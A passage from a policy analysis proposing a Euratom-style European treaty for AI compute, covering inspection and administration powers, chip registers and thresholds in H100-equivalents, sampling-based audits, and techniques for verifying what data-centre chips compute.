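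In 1987, this dependence delayed the Commission's inspection of Hoechst, a German chemical company, by ten weeks. Hoechst turned the inspectors away in January, and a German court refused the Commission's request for a search warrant. The inspection went ahead only in early April, after the German cartel office had obtained a warrant. The Court of Justice later upheld the inspection decision but confirmed that the Commission must follow national procedures when it needs force. A delay that long could cover much of a frontier training run. The current rules make a repeat less likely, because officials can apply for a warrant before they arrive.

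The Commission can also fine companies up to 1% of turnover for obstructing an inspection. In 2006, inspectors left documents overnight in a sealed room at the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON Energie and returned to find the seal broken. The Commission fined the company €38 million, and the EU courts upheld the fine.

Competition law lets the Commission order a company to end an infringement, and Article 8 allows interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission can't take over a company, but it has come close under the separate merger rules. In 2021 Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, bought the cancer-test developer Grail without waiting for approval. The Commission ordered that independent managers run Grail separately from Illumina while the case continued. Both companies were American, so the case is relevant to American AI developers. However, the Court of Justice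 ruled in 2024 that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the merger.

### Bank supervision, administrators and resolution

Governments gave the EU much more power over banks after the financial crisis. Since 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, currently about 110. Regulation 1024/2013 allows it to inspect banks on site, without warning if necessary (Article 12). As in competition law, it relies on national authorities if a bank resists. Article 16 allows it to restrict a bank's business and remove board members who no longer meet the legal standards for the job. It can also withdraw a bank's licence to operate.

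Under Articles 27 to 29 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, a supervisor can intervene before a bank breaches its requirements if a breach is likely in the near future, for example because the bank's finances are deteriorating quickly. The supervisor can demand changes, then remove the management and, if that would not be enough, appoint a temporary administrator. The administrator may replace the board or work alongside it, normally for up to a year. Because these rules come from a directive, the ECB has applied them through the national law of the bank's home country.

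The ECB appointed temporary administrators for the first time in January 2019, at Banca Carige in Genoa. The bank's largest shareholder had blocked a plan to raise capital, and most of the board had resigned. Two of the three administrators had been the bank's chairman and chief executive, but they could now prepare a rescue without answering to the old board. The three stayed until January 2020. A shareholder challenged the appointment, but an appeal against an ECB decision does not suspend it unless the Court orders otherwise.

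If a bank is failing and no private solution is available in time, the EU can put it into resolution, a procedure that keeps its essential services running while authorities sell, split or restructure it. Regulation 806/2014 gives this task to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency in Brussels. The Commission, and in some cases the Council, has 24 hours to object to the Board's plan. In June 2017 the ECB declared Spain's Banco Popular to be failing after customers had withdrawn large deposits. By the next morning the Board had wiped out the shareholders' investment and sold the bank to Santander for one euro.

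### How the powers compare

The table sets these powers beside those of Euratom.

| Law | Entry to premises | Stopping the activity | Control of management | Who decides | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | No, but evaluators can demand technical access, including to weights | Can keep a model off the market or have it recalled; no clear power over training | None | Commission | Information requests to more than 30 companies, 2026 |
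| AI Act, certain systems | Yes, at the operator's premises in the EU | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a system | None | AI Office | No inspection made public |
| Competition law | Yes | Can order a company to end an infringement | None, apart from separate managers in some merger cases | Commission | E.ON Energie, 2006 |
| Banking law | Yes | Can restrict business or withdraw a licence | Removal of managers, temporary administrators, resolution | ECB; Single Resolution Board for resolution | Banca Carige, 2019; Banco Popular, 2017 |
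| Euratom | Yes | Can withdraw nuclear materials | Administration for up to four months | Commission, which must agree on the administrator with the state | Fuel manufacturer at Lingen, 1990 |

### What a treaty would add

The right to enter premises is the weakest reason for a new treaty, because ordinary EU legislation can create one. The Omnibus did so for AI systems about eight months after the Commission proposed it, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU could presumably extend the right to models in the same way. A more ambitious law would also cover data-centre owners that develop no AI themselves, because they hold the records of who used the chips and when. The open letter that Uuk describes makes the related demand that the EU be able to check developers' claims about their compute use, which it now has to take largely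 on trust.

The larger gaps are the power to stop a training run before the model reaches the market and the power to take control of the developer. These powers belong together because an order to stop training is of little use if managers ignore it and treat the fine as a business expense, and an administrator needs legal grounds to halt work that the company would otherwise be free to continue.

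Banking law is a closer model than competition law for both inspection and administration. Competition law deals mostly with past conduct, and its main penalty is a fine. Bank supervisors act on signs of trouble, as an AI regulator would have to if a model in training showed dangerous abilities. The ECB also avoids two weaknesses of Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty: it does not need a government's agreement to appoint an administrator, and an appeal does not normally delay the appointment.

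The comparison with banks is limited because nobody in the EU needs a licence to train a model. A bank needs a licence before it opens, so the ECB can set conditions from the start and close the bank by withdrawing the licence. Supervisors can also measure a bank's capital and cash against fixed requirements, whereas there is no agreed figure that shows when an AI developer has become unsafe. The 10^25 threshold identifies models that need attention, but it does not distinguish well-run projects from reckless ones.

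Resolution is a less suitable model for AI than temporary administration. Selling Banco Popular to a stronger bank protected its depositors, but selling a dangerous model to a rival developer would just transfer the danger to the rival. Jurisdiction is another difficulty, because the ECB supervises banks established in participating countries, while the leading AI developers have their headquarters and most of their computing elsewhere. An administrator with authority over a European subsidiary might find that the staff and the model weights were both in California.

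## Deciding what to control and keeping count of it

Officials who want to stop a dangerous training run need to know which sites could host one. Euratom solves the equivalent problem for uranium and plutonium mostly through bookkeeping, under rules now set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). An AI treaty could use a similar system for chips. It would be easier to run than the nuclear one in some ways, but inspectors would learn less from it about what operators are doing.

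### How Euratom accounts for nuclear material

A company planning a reactor fuel factory must send the Commission and its own government a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, so that inspectors can say what they need while the plant is still being designed. By the time it first applies for a construction licence, it must also have reported the plant's owner, operator, location, purpose and capacity.

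The company declares the plant's technical characteristics in full, on a standard questionnaire, at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Inspectors have six months to send their initial observations, so they should normally respond before the plant starts operating. If the company later plans to change the plant's purpose or layout, it must declare this at least 20 days before work on the change begins.

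After consulting the operator and the government, the Commission then adopts a decision specific to that plant. It sets out how the operator must keep records, how often it must count its stock and what surveillance it must accept. The decision also divides the plant into "material balance areas". The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves each area and count everything inside it.

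Once material arrives, the company sends an inventory change report for each area every month, even if nothing has moved. Adding these changes to the last physical count gives the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. The company must repeat the physical count every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. It tells the Commission its plans 40 days ahead and reports the result within 30 days.

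Material unaccounted for is the difference between the physical count and the amount on the books. It is rarely zero in a factory that handles powders and liquids, because weighing and sampling are imprecise and some material stays behind in the equipment. Operators therefore have to test whether measurement uncertainty explains the difference. At the Lingen fuel factory in 1990, the difference was about 0.1% of the stock. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* called this minimal and treated it as a sign that nobody had diverted material.

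Separate rules cover material in transit. A carrier may accept it only against a signed receipt that states the quantity and type. Brokers must keep records of their deals for at least five years after the contract expires. If an operator learns that material may have gone missing, it must report this immediately, without waiting for the monthly report.

### Weighting material by its strategic value

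A kilogram of plutonium matters far more than a kilogram of natural uranium, so Euratom sets its main thresholds in effective kilograms. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

The formula expresses enrichment as a fraction, so 3% is 0.03, and then squares it. Doubling the enrichment therefore makes each kilogram count four times as much. Uranium enriched below a certain level has a small fixed weighting instead.

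| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 3.95% | 641 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Thorium, or uranium at 0.5% or below | 20,000 kg |

A site that holds more than one effective kilogram faces the full set of rules, while smaller holders have lighter duties. One aim of the new regulation was to reduce the burden on users of small amounts, according to the European Commission (2025). An operator must announce an export at least eight working days before packing if the consignment exceeds one effective kilogram, or if its shipments to the same country could exceed that amount over 12 months. The second condition prevents operators from avoiding the rule by splitting a consignment.

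The three boxes that the Lingen factory sent to the United States by mistake in May 1990 show how the formula works:

| Box | Weight | Enrichment | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.84 kg | 2.7% | 0.036 |
| 2 | 49.86 kg | 3.95% | 0.078 |
| 3 | 47.29 kg | 3.95% | 0.074 |
| Total | 146.99 kg | | 0.188 |

These weights appear to be for uranium oxide, which is about 88% uranium. Euratom's accounts use the weight of the uranium alone, which reduces the total to about 0.17 effective kilograms. Either way, the shipment was less than a fifth of the general threshold for announcing an export. The company still broke the notification rule, because the Commission's 1985 decision for that plant also required notice of smaller exports.

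An AI treaty should copy this arrangement. A general threshold keeps the system manageable, and the Commission can set stricter rules for a site that needs more attention.

### What a data-centre operator would declare

The operator of a large new data centre could follow the same sequence as the fuel company, sending a preliminary declaration when it applied for planning permission or a grid connection and a full one 200 days before the first accelerators arrived. Existing sites would need a transitional deadline. When a country joins the EU, its nuclear operators have 30 days to give the Commission an initial inventory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal from If Anyone Builds It for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, would give governments 120 days to locate and register their clusters.

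The declaration would start with the site and its chips. The draft treaty would require the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and details of the links between them. These links matter because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly.

Electricity use is a rough check on how many chips a site has. Malaysia is considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they are bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government also wants to compare declared imports with power consumption. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that chips' power draw varies in practice, and that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Power records could expose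 a site that has declared only half its chips, but probably not one that has hidden 1% of them.

The declaration must also cover owners and large customers. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips from abroad. Euratom puts most duties on the operator. This works for uranium because whoever uses it normally has it on site, but customers can use chips remotely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them, directly or indirectly.

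### A unit and a threshold for chips

The closest equivalent of the effective kilogram is the H100-equivalent, which measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator. The draft treaty bases it on total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers it multiplies. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip with a TPP of 39,600 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

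TPP measures arithmetic speed but not how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits performance on AI work. A US export rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, therefore combines a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A treaty could start with TPP alone, which is simple to calculate from published specifications, and add a memory bandwidth limit if manufacturers began designing chips to score low on TPP.

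Existing laws and proposals suggest three thresholds. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, applies above 12 million TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering data centres that use more than 1 megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s. It estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such data centres.

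We can compare these thresholds by calculating how long hardware at each one would take to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | 20 years |
| US remote-access rule | 758 | 154 days |
| 1-megawatt data centre | about 1,000 | 117 days |

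Real training runs usually take at least twice as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A threshold of about 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cover any site that could complete such a run within several months, and seems a reasonable point at which to require full accounts. Smaller clusters, perhaps down to the draft treaty's 16, could face the lighter duties that Euratom places on small holders of nuclear material, such as an annual declaration.

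An operator could try to avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. The US rule therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as one system. The draft treaty also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work on the same task. A European treaty would need a similar rule, for the same reason that Euratom adds up exports over 12 months.

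### Chip registers proposed or enacted in 2025–26

Operators' declarations are more reliable if officials can check them against records from the companies that made and sold the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023, so keeping a register that starts at the factory is more practical for chips than for most goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also have customs officers check shipments against the register and seize undeclared chips.

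These companies are all based outside the EU, so a European treaty could not easily compel them to report every sale. It could make importers report serial numbers instead. Under Euratom, an operator that imports more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material must notify the Commission at least five working days before unpacking it.

The United States came close to counting chips worldwide in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave countries chip allocations measured in total processing performance (TPP). Some approved data-centre operators would also have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

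The US Congress is now considering a narrower measure. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and lets the government choose among methods, including on-site audits, company attestations and signals from the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's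 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What it would record or control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Proposal | Every chip in a covered cluster, updated every 90 days, with 14 days' notice of transfers |
| US remote-access rule | In force | Large amounts of compute supplied to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes |
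| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Whether exported chips are still where they should be |
| Malaysian data-centre law | Under consideration | Operators, locations, GPU numbers and power use |

Only the US remote-access rule is in force, and it relies mainly on licences, so none of these schemes yet provides a general register that Europe could join. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates registers of both chips and data centres as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year.

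A new register would miss some chips at first. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that traders at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s despite US export controls. A complete register would be useful to thieves and hostile governments. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar risk in the 1991 START I treaty by exchanging the coordinates of their strategic arms under a classified agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as a precedent for chip registers.

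### A worked inventory for 20,000 accelerators

Consider a site whose books show 20,000 accelerators at the end of the year. Of these, 12,000 are H100s and 8,000 are a newer type that counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Its annual balance might look like this:

| Entry | H100s | Newer chips | All chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last physical count | 12,600 | 6,000 | 18,600 | 27,600 |
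| Received | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Sent to other sites | −400 | −300 | −700 | −1,150 |
| Destroyed, with certificate | −200 | −100 | −300 | −450 |
| Book inventory | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| New physical count | 12,000 | 7,800 | 19,800 | 31,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 200 | 200 | 500 |

The site is missing 200 chips, or 1% of its total. Because they are all of the newer type, they represent about 1.6% of its computing capacity. At full speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in about eight months, so the shortfall would matter if somebody had assembled them elsewhere.

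Inspectors could discover such a gap without checking every chip, by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If 1% are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Three hundred checks therefore give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, after which the inspectors could demand a full count. The size of the site makes little difference, so a site with 200,000 accelerators would also need about 300 checks.

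Sampling is much less useful for finding small gaps. If 20 of the 20,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 2,800 checks for the same 95% chance. Seven of the newer chips would exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and finding a gap of that size would take about 7,000 checks. This is another reason to set the threshold for full accounts well above 16, at least if inspectors rely on samples between full counts.

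The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict the checks or borrow chips from another site to fill the gaps. Rehman (2026) objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the American bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when inspectors will come can rearrange its stock beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice.

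Inspectors who start from the register cannot find chips that were never on it, so they should also choose racks at random and look up the serial numbers they find there. Records from importers and sellers would help identify chips that entered the country but that no operator declared.

### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

Chips are easier to count than uranium because inspectors can check them individually by serial number, while a fuel factory's records depend on weighing and sampling. At the example site, a difference of 0.1%, which the Commission considered minimal at Lingen, would be 20 chips, and measurement error could not explain it. The cause might still be innocent, because accelerators fail and operators replace them. The draft treaty therefore treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

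Counting chips does not show what they are used for. This matters more for chips than for uranium, because uranium's physical state limits its use. Reactor fuel enriched to 3.95% cannot make a bomb unless somebody enriches it further, but an AI chip can switch to training a frontier model without leaving its rack. An AI treaty would therefore have to require a declared purpose for each large group of chips, such as training, running finished models or scientific computing. Inspectors would need separate methods to check what the chips compute.

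A chip count still limits how much computation a site could have done. The 32,000 H100-equivalents in the example could perform at most about 10^27 operations in a year. If a developer declared a larger training run there in that time, inspectors would know that the declaration was wrong or that other chips were involved. They could also use the register to identify the few sites that warrant the most expensive checks.

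A fixed threshold becomes less useful as AI developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. The H100-equivalent adjusts for faster chips but not for better training methods. If the treaty aims to supervise the most advanced developers, a fixed threshold may work for some time, because those developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models and still need very large sites. If it aims to prevent anyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability, the threshold must fall as that capability takes less computation to reach.

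The draft treaty would counter the erosion in two ways. The head of its new agency could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from a council of governments. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. This would slow the erosion directly, but it would affect universities and published science, going far beyond anything in Euratom's safeguards, so adjustable thresholds are a better fit for a European treaty.

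Euratom's formula is in a regulation that the Commission makes and the Council approves, so changing it doesn't require a treaty amendment. But the latest regulation took 17 months from the Commission's proposal to adoption. An AI treaty would need a faster route, such as a temporary change by the Commission that lapses unless the Council approves it.

Inventory accounting does not work for model weights, because someone can copy them without removing anything from the inventory. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for model weights, but the November 2026 rule abolished it. Chip accounting gives some indirect protection, since a thief would need many accelerators to run a frontier model for large numbers of users. It offers little protection against someone who needs to run only a few copies for a cyberattack, or who rents chips under a false name.

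A different part of the Euratom regulation suits weights better. Operators must send the Commission a special report if containment changes unexpectedly so that someone could remove nuclear material, even if none is missing. An AI treaty could require a developer to report any security failure that made it possible to copy the weights, even without evidence that anyone had done so.

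## Inspecting: rights of entry and what an inspector could verify in a data centre

A register of chips is useful only if officials can check it against the chips in the data centre. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives inspectors the right to make this kind of check for nuclear materials, and most of it would carry over to data centres with few changes. Verifying how the chips are used is harder, because inspectors can see the chips but not what they are computing.

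### Article 81 step by step

The Commission recruits its own inspectors. Before it sends one to a country for the first time, it must consult that country's government, and this consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits there. The government can object, but nothing in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives it a veto. The IAEA has less freedom, because its agreement with Euratom's members requires both the Community and the states to consent to the inspectors it appoints, as Mildenstein notes in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

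On arrival, inspectors present a document that proves their authority. They then have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the materials, equipment or installations under safeguards. They can come unannounced because the treaty doesn't require notice. Their access extends only as far as the safeguards require. The preamble to the latest safeguards regulation, which governments approved in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025), repeats this limit.

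An AI treaty would need to define "all data" carefully. Uranium and the records about it are usually at the same plant, but a company may keep the logs of a training run on a server elsewhere, and the engineers who started the run may never have visited the data centre. The treaty should therefore cover any records that the company can retrieve from the site or from its European offices. It should also define access to people. Article 81 does not specify whether employees must answer questions, and it does not protect them from retaliation by their employer. These gaps matter more for AI than for uranium, because engineers could often tell inspectors what a cluster is doing faster than any instrument could.

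A government may ask for its own officials to accompany the inspectors, but the escorts must not delay or impede them. This implies that inspectors can start without waiting for a late escort. A new treaty should make this explicit, because a ten-minute delay is long enough to stop a computing job.

If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must request an order from the President of the Court of Justice, who has three days to decide. If there is "danger in delay", the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. Either way, the national authorities must then give the inspectors access to the places named in the order. Like competition inspectors, Euratom's inspectors thus depend on national police to open a locked door, but a single European judge decides quickly. By contrast, Hoechst's resistance held up a competition inspection for ten weeks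 in 1987.

The Commission may never have needed this procedure. Mildenstein lists Euratom's sanctions case by case but mentions no inspection that required an order from the President, and no published court decision appears to record one. A nuclear operator has strong reasons to admit inspectors, since it needs a national licence and a steady supply of fuel, and a refusal would look like an admission of wrongdoing. These reasons are weaker for an AI developer, which needs no licence and might gain from a delay of three days. The lack of cases is therefore reassuring about nuclear operators but is weak evidence of how the procedure would work against a company that resisted inspection.

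The emergency order also has gaps that a drafter should close. The treaty sets no clear deadline for the President's approval and no rule for what happens to the evidence if the President refuses. An AI treaty could apply the three-day limit to this approval and bar the Commission from using anything collected under an order the President later rejects.

Even three days may be too long to protect evidence. An operator can delete logs in seconds, whereas several tonnes of uranium will probably still be on the site when the President rules. The duty to preserve records should begin when inspectors present their papers, even if the company contests the visit. Inspectors should also be able to seal server rooms while they wait for the ruling, as EU officials already can in competition cases.

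### How Euratom inspects in practice

Euratom tells operators about most inspections in advance so that they can adjust their work schedules. It can do this because diverting material is technically difficult in many plants, especially power reactors, and a few days' warning would not make it much easier. Inspectors also make some visits with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice. They made 82 such visits in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some at the IAEA's request. Both were pandemic years, so the numbers may not be typical.

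An AI inspectorate would need a different mix of announced and unannounced inspections. Inspectors could give notice of a full chip count, because it disrupts operators' work and is hard to fake if inspectors choose the sample on the day. They should check what the chips are doing without notice, because an operator can switch a cluster from one job to another in minutes.

A right of entry does not guarantee that inspectors can verify what is inside. At Sellafield in England, Euratom's inspectors could enter the building that housed an old storage pond, but high radiation and murky water prevented them from verifying the nuclear material in it. The Commission raised the problem with the British government in 2004. A data centre presents a similar difficulty because the computation inspectors would want to check happens inside sealed chips.

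Governments watch how often inspectors come. Before national ambassadors agreed on the new safeguards rules in June 2024, their discussions had centred on the level of inspections (Pacheco, 2024). *Centralized Monitoring Of Inspection Data In France* (Debruyne and Breton, 2021) describes how France has a technical institute collect data on every Euratom inspection of its plants, which the French authorities use to judge how well the Commission is applying the safeguards. AI inspectors should expect the same attention, and regular reports on the number and length of their visits would help them answer complaints.

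### Joint inspections with the IAEA

The IAEA has inspected civil nuclear plants in most Euratom countries since its agreement with the Community entered into force in 1977. At first it mostly watched Euratom's inspectors and sent as many people as Euratom did. At the more sensitive plants, such as those handling plutonium, the two bodies formed joint teams. Mildenstein reports that this led to systematic duplication and unnecessary cost.

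In April 1992 the two organisations replaced these arrangements with the New Partnership Approach. Under its central rule, "one job, one person", an inspector from one body carries out a task and the other body uses the result, with quality checks so that each can still reach its own conclusion. They also share laboratories, training and equipment, and use instruments instead of people where they can.

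Unannounced visits are still awkward to coordinate. The IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice of some random inspections. Euratom has to take part in these, so it keeps inspectors on standby. The IAEA has also carried out some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand.

Euratom does not routinely look for undeclared activity, which leaves that search to the IAEA. The additional protocol that gives the agency wider access has been in force in the EU since April 2004 and in some cases allows visits at less than two hours' notice. Under the protocol, Euratom does little more than pass on information.

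A case that ended in 2021 shows how IAEA and Euratom inspections can complement each other. IAEA inspectors, using their wider access, found nuclear material that was missing from a European operator's accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, poorly stored. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission, which had not found the material itself, issued a warning.

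No worldwide AI agency exists to search for undeclared sites on behalf of a European inspectorate, so an AI treaty would have to provide that power itself. Copying Article 81 would leave it unclear whether inspectors had the power. Mildenstein sees strong arguments that the article already covers undeclared material, but finds it equally plausible that the drafters never meant Euratom to look for it. A new treaty should expressly allow the Commission to visit an undeclared site if it has specific evidence, such as unexplained electricity use or undeclared chip imports. Because the site's owner might have nothing to do with AI, a judge should normally approve the visit first.

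The IAEA's experience also suggests that a very broad power may go unused. Its agreement with Euratom's members allows "special inspections" that go beyond the usual places and information, but the states resisted these so fiercely that the agency has rarely used them. If the inspection plan included a modest number of visits to undeclared sites each year, any single visit would look less like an accusation.

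### What inspectors can see and measure

Suppose inspectors visit the site described earlier, which has 12,000 H100s and 8,000 accelerators of a newer type. They can check serial numbers against the register, then use physical measurements to test the rest of the operator's declaration.

Electricity use is the most informative of these. An H100 and its share of the server use up to about 1.3 kilowatts, and a newer chip perhaps 1.8. The computers at this site would therefore draw about 30 megawatts at full load. A reading of 40 megawatts would suggest undeclared machines. A steady reading of 10 would mean that most of the chips were idle or lightly used, even if the logs showed heavy use.

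Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system provides a second estimate:

heat in kilowatts = water flow in litres per second × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C

If the cooling water warms by 10°C, it must flow at about 710 litres per second to carry away 30 megawatts of heat. Inspectors can measure the flow by attaching their own meter to the outside of a pipe, so they need not rely on the operator's electricity meter.

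The pattern of a data centre's power use gives some indication of whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this made the site's power use jump by tens of megawatts at a time. When a data centre is answering users' questions, its power use tends to rise and fall with demand over the day.

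Power readings have become a less reliable way to distinguish training from ordinary service to customers. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and then adjusting its weights according to the results, and the attempts use the chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Power readings can therefore show how heavily a site is using its chips, but they cannot prove that nobody is training a model there.

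Inspectors can trace the fast network cables between chips to work out the largest group that could share one training job. They can also judge from the site's external links how easily it could work with another site. Software can divide up a network without anyone moving a cable, so the layout sets an upper limit on the size of a job but doesn't show which jobs ran.

### Checking what the chips compute

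Workload verification starts with the operator's logs. Inspectors can test them with a version of Euratom's material balance, using chip-hours in place of kilograms. The example site has 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its accounts might look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 9.0 |
| Serving customers | 3.6 |
| Repairs and faults | 0.6 |
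| Idle | 0.9 |
| Unaccounted for | 0.3 |
| Total available | 14.4 |

The gap is about 2%. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, those hours would allow about 7 × 10^23 operations, or a fifteenth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A gap of this size in a single month would not matter much, but inspectors should investigate if it recurred.

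Accurate logs of large training runs contain many irregular events, such as hardware failures. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, many of them due to faulty hardware. Inspectors could compare such interruptions with repair records and power readings, which would make a log harder to falsify. An operator could still falsify one, so inspectors also need some way to test whether the logged work took place.

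*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method that much later research builds on. The developer keeps a record of its training data and code, and regularly saves the model's weights in files called checkpoints. The chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips match the developer's record. They then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, to see whether they get the same result.

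The time needed to repeat the work depends on how much of it inspectors check. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations is divided into 10,000 equal stretches. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take about seven hours to repeat one stretch. Thirty checks would take nine days and have a 96% chance of exposing a false record if a tenth of its stretches were false. If only 1% were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks for the same confidence, which would take nearly three months.

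Storage is another constraint. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights can take up about 14 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would need about 140 petabytes. Selecting checkpoints at random during the run would reduce this burden. The developer would register a fingerprint of each checkpoint as it was made, and a random draw soon afterwards would determine which checkpoints it had to keep.

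Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order in which chips add them can change the last digits. These differences grow over many training steps, and inspectors might mistake them for cheating. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024) got identical training results on three types of Nvidia chip by recording how each calculation was rounded. Their largest language model had about 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

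In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers made the calculations run in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. An operator might accept that slowdown for a sample of its work but would probably resist it for all of it.

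Other methods tolerate small differences and look for larger ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) stores a compact summary of a model's internal calculations, which a checker can compare with its own. In tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy given the same random numbers. It could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to lower precision, using about 300 tokens (word fragments).

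These tests show that an answer came from the declared model, but not that the operator reported every answer or that all its chips were doing declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to combine them with the chip-hour balance and an independent record of activity.

That independent record could come from hardware. Some AI accelerators can already produce a signed statement of the software they started with, a feature designed to reassure cloud customers. It is harder for an inspector to rely on this statement, because the inspected company owns the machine and can open it. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat such protections on current Intel, AMD and Nvidia equipment. Inspectors could instead attach their own sealed devices to the network links between chips, much as Euratom leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants.

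Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious opponents. Using several layers is sensible because each has a different weakness.

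| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Which chips are present | Usable now |
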